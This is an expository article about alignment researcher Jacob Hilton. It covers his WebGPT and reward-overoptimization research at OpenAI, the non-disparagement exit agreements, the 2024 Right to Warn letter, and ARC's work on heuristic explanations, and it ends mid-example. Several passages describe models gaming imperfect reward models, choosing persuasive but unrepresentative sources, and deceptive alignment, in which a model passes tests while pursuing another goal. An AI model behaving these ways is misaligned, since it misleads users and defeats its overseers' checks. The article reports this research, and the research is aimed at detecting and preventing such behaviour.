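# Jacob Hilton: alignment research at OpenAI and ARC, and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

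## Research at OpenAI: WebGPT and the limits of learned rewards, up to 2022

Jacob Hilton is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. At OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, Hilton helped train models on human judgements and then measure how such training goes wrong. Hilton later joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and shifted to trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internals. Hilton led ARC for a time and is now its vice president of research. In June 2024 Hilton signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to speak about risks without retaliation.

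Hilton came to AI from set theory. *Combinatorics of countable ordinal topologies* (2016), Hilton's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, studies infinite ordered sets as topological spaces. Hilton proved that for any countable ordinal α and any finite k, some countable ordinal is so large that every two-colouring of its pairs of points leaves either a copy of α with all its pairs in the first colour or k points with all their pairs in the second. According to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Hilton's work at OpenAI covered human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). Hilton was there by December 2021, when the WebGPT paper gave an OpenAI address, and was still there in October 2022. Hilton was recruiting for ARC by 12 June 2023, the date given for an ARC hiring post on GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for the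 forum LessWrong.

### Learning from human feedback

Hilton's main OpenAI papers concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better, and RLHF uses those judgments to train the model. The process usually has four steps.

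1. People do the task themselves, and developers train a language model to imitate these demonstrations.
2. The imitating model writes pairs of answers to the same question, and people mark the better one.
3. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons. It gives each answer a single number r, and the fitting adjusts the network until 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) matches the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. A lead of one point means a preference of about 73%.
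4. Developers optimize the language model against r. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone: the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n uses the same reward model as reinforcement learning, so it has the same weakness. The model's score is an estimate of what people want, and selecting the highest-scoring answer can favor answers whose scores are too high.

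### WebGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, could write fluent answers to questions but could not look anything up. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave it a text-based browser. Nakano, Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman jointly led the project, wrote the code, ran all the data collection and experiments, and wrote the paper.

At each step the model received a written summary with the question, the text of the current page around a cursor, and a few other details. It had to respond with one command from a short list, which let it search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. Each step began from a fresh context, so the model had no record of earlier steps except what was in the summary.

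Whenever the model used the command to quote a passage, the environment stored the extract with the page's title and domain name as a reference. The model browsed until it chose to stop or hit a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its references. It then received the question and the references and wrote its answer. The references were meant to help the labellers, who compared answers. They spared labellers from having to research the subject to check a claim. Labellers only had to judge whether the sources supported the answer, which is much easier to write instructions for and to agree on.

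Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people answered questions through a more user-friendly version of the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. It trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. The team trained GPT-3 models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tried imitation alone, reinforcement learning, best-of-n with n set to 4, 16 or 64, and combinations of these.

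In the best-performing method, the 175-billion-parameter imitator wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose one. Labellers preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. A model that only imitates the demonstrators should not exceed 50% on this test unless it is less erratic than they are, so the extra six points suggest that the system learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the demonstrations.

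Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system scored 23%, though with much less computing power. Nakano and colleagues gave the 69% less weight than the 56%. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and people who post there want original, simple explanations, which the labellers were not looking for. The team also had to strip out WebGPT's references for the Reddit comparison, so the labellers could not easily check facts.

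The team tested WebGPT's truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which Hilton had written with Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans earlier in 2021. It consists of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than any GPT-3 model but worse than people. The second number matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. The largest GPT-3 model gave exactly that reply to 49% of the questions under one of the two prompts the team tried, while WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer.

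Some of WebGPT's answers were bad. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it relied on an unreliable source and said that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The team guessed that training on ELI5 had not prepared the model for questions chosen to elicit wrong answers. They also believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they had only indirect evidence. They never tested this directly because labellers found subtle inventions hard to spot.

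That last difficulty affects the whole approach, because a reward model can only learn to penalize what labellers notice. Nakano and colleagues recognized that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that labellers will find convincing, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. They thought they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. One remedy they proposed was debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim. Citations also make an answer look authoritative, so users may trust it more than they should.

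Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers only 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 gave hardly any benefit over best-of-64 alone. Part of the reason may be that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and choose with hindsight. But the team also suspected overoptimization, which means pushing a model so hard towards an imperfect reward that the quality people care about falls. They noted that the reward model was easy to overoptimize, especially with reinforcement learning.

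### Truthfulness as practice for alignment

In January 2022, Hilton explained in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* why an alignment researcher would build a system that answers Reddit questions, and asked for criticism of this choice. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the broad abilities of a person. Hilton used "warm-up" to mean a research goal that people could reach within a few years, that leads to useful projects along the way, and whose structure resembles the problem of aligning AGI.

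Hilton's candidate was a language model that is useful, competitive with the best systems of its day, and only rarely states "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have detected this. The feasibility condition excludes errors caused by limited capability. The remaining errors are a minor form of misalignment that researchers can study now. Hilton's target was that 99.9% of unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehood, and that 90% of AI researchers should fail to extract a negligent falsehood within ten messages. Hilton thought the methods of WebGPT, together with some form of debate and adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them), could meet this target without any fundamental new insight.

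Hilton listed the assumptions behind his case for truthful models. He considered them comparatively promising if transformative AI was about 10 to 40 years away, resembled modern deep learning and arrived gradually, if alignment did not need vastly more theory, and if much of the danger lay outside the best-described scenario, in which AI systems seek power for themselves. He was unsure how hard alignment would be and wanted both practical and theoretical research, with truthful models as one part of that work.

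The main objection in the comments was that apparent success could be misleading. The commenter suggested that a language model may be doing something like interpolation between examples it has seen. If so, researchers could get honest answers to most human questions without the model ever having to extrapolate, and then feel pressure to declare the alignment problem 98% solved. The remaining 2%, where the model does have to extrapolate, would contain the entire original problem. Hilton agreed that this was a real pitfall and that the value of the work could depend on avoiding it, and he pointed to adversarial training as the part of the plan that would address it. The commenter still objected that adding the hard cases to the training data only slightly widens the range in which the model can interpolate.

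Another commenter imagined methods that keep simple AIs truthful but fail once the AIs become clever, much as children stop believing in Santa Claus. Hilton thought that language models had not yet shown clear signs of deliberate deception or power-seeking, and that gradual progress would give researchers a better chance of catching these early.

The first commenter's argument seems stronger, partly because of points Hilton had already granted. Hilton wrote in the post that aligned AGI must avoid even a single sufficiently bad failure, but a model that met the 99.9% target could still state one negligent falsehood in every thousand claims. Hilton had also reported signs that optimizing for human judgement was already breaking down with WebGPT, and researchers could measure how quickly it breaks down.

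### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People had often seen the effect, but fitting a curve to it takes an enormous number of human judgements. The researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels (holding back a tenth for validation), optimized a language model against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

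They also needed a measure of how much optimization had taken place. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimized model π with the starting model π_init. For each answer that π writes, take the logarithm of the probability π gives it divided by the probability π_init gives it, and average over answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers worked with its square root:

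d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

Two formulas fitted the gold score R, which they set to zero for the starting model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the effect of a given n can be calculated. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the experiments, the true reward is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4.

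| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Sampling four answers gives nearly two thirds of the available gain, and going from 64 to 147 adds almost nothing. Past the peak, the gold score declines slowly as n increases, because d grows only with the square root of log n. At 24 million samples, the selected answers are no better on average than a single random one by the gold standard, although they score very highly on the proxy.

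The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers acknowledged that the formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given result, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before falling.

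The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then matched an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both methods, so their peak was higher and further out. Proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

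Two findings were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it performed better to begin with, but it did not overoptimize any sooner. And a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning, a precaution the WebGPT team had taken, worked no better than stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

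If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising, so this kind of noise can explain a low α but not a downturn. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the downturn to answers unlike any the proxy had seen in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimization keeps making answers longer well after this has stopped helping. Fresh labels should reduce this problem. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k.

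The synthetic design cannot show how the results would differ with people in place of the gold model. The gold model never contradicts itself, and because it is a reward model built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, it may share mistakes with them that people would not make. More importantly, the experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want, which is the one that worried the WebGPT team. A labeller who is fooled by a well-chosen but misleading reference gives a wrong label, and a proxy that learns this label perfectly shows no overoptimization in this set-up. The researchers called this the main limitation of the work. They also cautioned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

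These numbers all date from the GPT-3 era, but the basic finding has held up. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also studied how the amount of preference data affects the results, which the 2022 paper had not settled. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Past a certain point, more optimization is useless without more data, and the gain from more data grows very slowly. Doubling √log M requires raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

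The experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well but do not determine the exact form. For the smallest proxy, √log M explains 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explains 99.0%, while with noisy labels log M fits very slightly better. √log M has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies when the labels are free of noise. The theory explains the ceiling on reward better than it explains the fall that follows. Its central proof uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data, and a policy that optimizes such an estimate levels off without getting worse. Real reward models are not that good, and the β term of 2022 still has no comparable derivation.

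Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus that developers should keep an optimized model within a fixed divergence of its starting point. They cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduces the damage, and other work that finds the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. They expect the problem to get worse with AI agents that run for long periods. They tested best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. Four years later, their experiments still use a gold model in place of people, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

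## Hilton's judgement of OpenAI, the exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2022 to 2026

In the summer of 2022 many people who worked on alignment distrusted OpenAI because they thought it was hurrying towards AGI without knowing how to make it safe. Hilton, still an employee, responded on 25 August with *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, but Hilton wrote the post on his own initiative and described its views as personal.

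Hilton first confirmed several of the critics' beliefs. About half of OpenAI's staff were researchers, and Hilton estimated that roughly 100 of them worked on capabilities (making models more able), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Most interpretability research had stopped after a group of staff left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, now a competitor.

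Hilton then rejected five claims.

- **OpenAI ignores scalable alignment**, the search for methods that still work on models too capable for people to supervise. Hilton pointed to several projects, WebGPT among them.
- **Most alignment staff left for Anthropic.** The main alignment team, leaving aside interpretability, had seven members at the time of the split. Four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic.
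- **OpenAI is purely for-profit.** A nonprofit board held the highest authority, and all investors had signed paperwork that put the mission ahead of profit.
- **OpenAI overlooks the danger of a race.** In its charter it had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
- **Its leaders dismiss existential risk.** They had told staff at several company meetings that safety work needed to grow, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had begun to spend half his time on it.

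Hilton thought OpenAI's leaders understood the basic case for concern and cared about existential risk, though they also weighed other things. In his view, they disagreed with their critics mostly about facts. They expected AI to advance more gradually, were more hopeful about solving alignment by experiment, and worried more about malicious people building AGI first. Hilton expected them to change their minds if the evidence was clear enough.

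Hilton also thought that OpenAI should put more into alignment and that its release of GPT-3 had increased competition over large language models. If forced to choose, Hilton would probably have chosen slower capabilities work over faster, all else equal, but was "very unsure".

### The safetywashing objection

Adam Scholl, commenting under the post, thought its effect was much like "safetywashing", or making a company look more careful about safety than it is, though Scholl did not accuse Hilton of intending this. Scholl argued that basically nobody held three of the five misconceptions, so rebutting them only looked like an answer to criticism. Scholl considered the figures about Anthropic technically true but thought they underplayed an exodus of safety-minded people who had found the leadership too reckless. In Scholl's view, only the rebuttal of the last misconception, about the leaders'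 attitude to existential risk, fairly addressed a real criticism.

Another commenter had compared the post to the tobacco company Philip Morris promising a smoke-free future. Hilton replied that such rhetoric was an excellent way to discourage OpenAI employees from ever talking to the alignment community. Scholl answered that critics had softened their criticism for years for exactly this reason, and it had not worked. An OpenAI employee asked whether the only problem was the claim that the misconceptions were common, and noted that the Anthropic passage now included a warning that it was not the full story.

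Scholl seems right about Anthropic. Counting only one team makes the split look smaller than it was, because it leaves out interpretability, where the losses were heaviest. The wider charge is less convincing, since a post written to reassure would be unlikely to open with a ratio of three capabilities researchers to every alignment researcher.

The next dispute was over non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which a person promises not to criticize a company. A commenter in the same thread was already troubled that some former employees had signed them. If the people who knew most could not speak, their silence was weak evidence that all was well.

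### The exit agreements

Hilton left OpenAI in 2023 and signed one of these agreements. Departing employees received a document called a general release. In the copy that became public, the employee gave up any claim the release covered, except for charges before government agencies that the law does not allow people to waive. The employee also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, which could cover true statements. The promise had no end date, and anyone who broke it was liable for any damages OpenAI might incur.

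Employees had a strong reason to sign. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, and it threatened to cancel their vested equity, the part they had already earned, or to prevent them from selling it. This vested equity was often worth millions of dollars. Being unable to sell it could be nearly as bad as losing it, because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded and staff could sell only when the company arranged a sale.

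Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Someone who had signed could not explain why they never criticized OpenAI, so outsiders could easily take their silence for contentment.

The terms of the exit agreement became public in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign it and described its terms to the news site Vox. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper then saw the agreement. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on 17 May, Piper reported the lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to equity, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it.

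Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The documents show that this power was part of the company's founding paperwork for employee equity, not something the personnel department added on its own. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew about the provision.

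On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). According to Quartz, the company also told reporters that it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

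Once released, Hilton said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that the reason for signing was "no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Hilton had left on good terms and had not planned to criticize OpenAI, but was disappointed to give up the right to do so. The release message did not settle whether OpenAI could still decide who was allowed to sell equity. Hilton said it could, and asked the company to promise former staff equal access to sales that they could enforce in court.

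### What the release left in force

A week later a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The name comes from "warrant canaries", notices on some websites stating that the government has never demanded their users' data. The operator removes the notice if a demand arrives, so readers can infer the demand from the notice's absence. The post listed more than 500 people who might have signed OpenAI's agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being released, and invited the others to say whether they were free of them. Some of those listed had since moved into AI policy or safety testing, including Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who by then headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

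Replies to the post showed that OpenAI had not sent everyone the same email. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another, sent to someone who had worked there in 2017, lifted the bans on criticizing OpenAI and recruiting its staff "but nothing else", according to the recipient, who still had to ask the company for permission to mention the agreement. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the original contract required both parties to sign any change, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

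Hilton disclosed in the thread that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been bound by the contract until recently. He thought the company had withdrawn it for nearly everyone, with the likely exceptions of Anthropic's founders and a few other senior people with mutual agreements. Piper agreed, and about half a dozen former employees whom Piper had interviewed before the release later said they were no longer bound. Apart from the mutual cases, Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received an email releasing them. People who left earlier did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking. This is good evidence that OpenAI mostly kept its word, though it comes from people willing to talk to a journalist.

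The sharper disagreement was about what the agreement had forbidden. The post described it as a ban on criticism and on anything else that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. On that reading, a former employee who wrote a strict regulation could have been in breach. The authors relied on a clause under which the employee agreed "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" its staff, founders, suppliers, vendors and investors. They took "interfere" to cover anything that impairs a business, including its valuation. Hilton thought the clause only prohibited stealing OpenAI's business relationships, for example by luring away its investors. On 1 June the authors added a note giving Hilton's reading and saying that they were not lawyers and were not confident he was wrong.

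Hilton's reading fits the text better. The clause names particular relationships, and the next sentence deals with disparagement separately, which would be unnecessary if the clause already covered every kind of harm to the company.

But the narrower reading offers only limited reassurance, because people act on what they fear a company might do. One commenter imagined a researcher whose safety test makes OpenAI look worse than its competitors. The researcher might worry that the result counted as disparagement, or that OpenAI would retaliate through the researcher's equity whatever the contract meant. A researcher who was not influenced could not prove it, and the secrecy clause kept readers from knowing they had a reason to ask.

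In the first comment in the thread, Hilton had played this down, arguing that people in policy jobs already avoid criticizing particular companies, so the agreements would make little difference to them. After a reply, Hilton conceded that the comment was too strong and called it "highly inappropriate" for a company developing such a technology to issue these agreements so widely, so aggressively and in secret. The agreements did more damage, in Hilton's view, when the signer was more prominent. Hilton added that it was hard to know how far they had changed anyone's behaviour. Some people may have felt quite constrained, and others may never have noticed the clause when they signed.

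Barnes said the non-disparagement agreement had only a slight effect. Barnes had assumed that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people over reasonable criticism, and had never thought about losing equity. In Barnes's experience, researchers held back criticism more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the favours that labs can withhold, and a wish to be seen as neutral. All three remained after OpenAI released people from non-disparagement.

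### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter mainly about confidentiality. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hilton and Kokotajlo both signed by name.

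The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share. Employees are among the few people who could hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

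1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or retaliate by holding back vested equity.
2. Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. Companies should let employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
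4. If the other channels fail, companies should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public.

In public comments on the letter, Hilton connected it to the companies' safety promises, which were mostly voluntary. Outsiders had no good way to check whether a company was keeping them. Employees could check, but the public could rely on employees only if they could speak without fear of retaliation. In the 2022 post, by contrast, Hilton had offered the charter and the investor paperwork as reasons to think better of OpenAI.

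OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It mentioned an anonymous hotline for employees and a new safety committee of its board. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought whistleblower protection was a sensible idea but the letter was a serious mistake. Achiam warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved the right to publish what they heard whenever their conscience required it. This is a real drawback of the fourth request, and the condition that other channels must fail first reduces it only partly, since the employee would presumably judge when those channels had failed.

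The letter can also be criticized for covering legal protection in much more detail than danger. The signatories listed the risks in one sentence, from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and described no incident at any company. A reader who doubted that OpenAI was doing anything dangerous would have found little there to change their mind. But the most persuasive details were likely to be confidential, which made them difficult for the signatories to include.

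By late 2026, AI companies had come closer to meeting the letter's first request than any of its others. OpenAI had granted most of it before the letter was published. In July 2024, Anthropic told former employees that they could disclose their own non-disparagement agreements, and that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

The second is partly law in California. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a substantial danger of catastrophe. The danger need not involve a breach of the law, which addresses the signatories' complaint about older statutes. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks,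 and it does not protect them if they go to the public.

The European Union has gone further on the third and fourth requests in one respect. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act. They cover former workers and, in some cases, protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act. But they wouldn't protect an employee who reported something dangerous but legal, because they only cover breaches.

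### The 2025 court brief and open letter

In April 2025 Hilton and eleven other former employees filed a brief in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. They argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring, in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business, would violate the company's mission. They wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people and had repeatedly assured staff that this control was critical. The other signatories included Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both given Hilton feedback on his 2022 post. That post cited the nonprofit's authority as its only answer to the charge that OpenAI was purely for-profit.

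Later that month Hilton signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, while the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, so the campaign probably mattered, but nobody can separate the effect of Hilton's two documents from that of the other pressure on OpenAI.

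The revised plan did not satisfy critics. They objected that no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its public purpose, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article about OpenAI's letter defending the plan. The plan would also leave enforcement more to shareholders and less to public agencies.

OpenAI settled some of this in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) that October. The committee that reviews the safety of OpenAI's models belongs to the nonprofit, not the business, and the two bodies must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval. The former employees had wanted the nonprofit to keep control, and formally it did. It is unclear whether the committee would ever refuse a profitable release.

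### Hilton's revisions of the 2022 post

Hilton has reviewed the post three times. The first review, in December 2023, was mild. Hilton wrote that the post was somewhat obsolete because OpenAI had since explained its approach to safety much more fully, and that readers had found it more defensive than intended. Hilton's main regret was bringing up the Anthropic split without being able to do it justice, when the point was only that OpenAI still had people working on alignment.

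Hilton was under the non-disparagement agreement when writing the review, and readers had no way of knowing. Hilton has not attributed the review's mildness to the agreement, and the 2024 statement suggests there was little criticism to hold back in 2023. But in 2026 Hilton wrote that the review no longer reflected current views as well, "at least, not in its tone", and such an agreement would be most likely to affect tone.

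The second review dates from May 2024, the month of the exit-agreement reports, and assesses how accurate the post was when it appeared. In March 2026 Hilton still roughly endorsed that assessment, but said his views "skew somewhat more negative".

The March 2026 note says that many of the post's claims are no longer true of OpenAI and that Hilton no longer holds many of the opinions in it. Hilton also warns readers that the company and the people who run it are strongly inclined to mislead, with statements "designed to obscure the truth".

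Hilton did not list the outdated claims, but some are easy to find. Sutskever and Jan Leike both left in May 2024. Leike, who led alignment work, complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products. The corporate structure that Hilton described no longer exists.

The note gives no reasons for the change of opinion either. The exit agreements and the restructuring are the most likely reasons, since Hilton publicly opposed both, and in both cases OpenAI's assurances had proved less reliable than they seemed, but this is inferred from the order of events. Hilton may also have learned more about earlier conduct after leaving, which would fit the slightly harsher view of how accurate the post had been in 2022.

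Hilton's 2026 note judges the honesty of OpenAI's leaders more harshly than Scholl had. Scholl thought OpenAI reckless but was willing to bet that its leaders were good people trying hard to make things go well. Hilton's warning also weakens the original case for the leaders, much of which rested on what they had told staff at meetings and what the company had put in its charter. The estimate of 100 capabilities researchers to 30 on alignment does not depend on the leaders' word in the same way, and the critics had found that number worrying.

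## First work at ARC: explaining networks and estimating rare failures, 2023 to 2024

Hilton, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote ARC's June 2023 hiring post, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. They were then the only permanent members of its theory team, which Christiano led. They wanted people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, even if they had never worked on alignment, because the research had run into concrete mathematical problems.

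In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said that RLHF is good at improving a model's average behaviour on familiar kinds of input but gives no good guarantees about the worst case. Hilton's worst case was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal, which it may pursue later. A model that can tell when it is in training could pass every behavioural test, so ARC wanted to use a model's internals to predict what it would do.

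Even without deception, testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, testers can expect to see it about once in a billion runs, but they have a 37% chance of not seeing it at all. Three billion runs reduce that chance to about 5%. A widely used model may process that many inputs quickly.

### Best guesses instead of proofs

ARC supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) on a simple task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but required a very long proof. Proofs that used the network's structure were shorter but gave looser bounds.

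In June 2024, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Hilton welcomed this work but argued that proofs would never scale to large networks. A proof must allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including accidental ones, and each allowance loosens the bound. It is also hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though 1/10 is the obvious guess if nothing favours any digit.

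ARC wanted to make guesses of this kind systematic. A heuristic argument uses the structure of a computation to give a best estimate of a quantity, without proving that the estimate is correct. It relies on the presumption of independence, treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns an estimate.

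ARC gave the example in *Research update* of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, each of the twenty counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If a calculation shows that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. If the next digit turns out to be 4, the estimate returns to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is exact.

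ARC also tried the approach on the transformer from the proof work. It approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, which gave estimates much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds. Unlike a proved lower bound, however, an estimate can be too high, so anyone relying on it has to trust that the search for structure was thorough enough.

### Surprise accounting

Hilton also proposed a way to measure how good an explanation is. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise of a phenomenon has two parts:

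total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation's surprise depends on how many things in it are true by coincidence, so an elaborate explanation is only worthwhile if it removes more surprise than it adds.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same eight inputs, and a final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

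| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin flip. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Noticing the gate takes one bit of explanation and lowers the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

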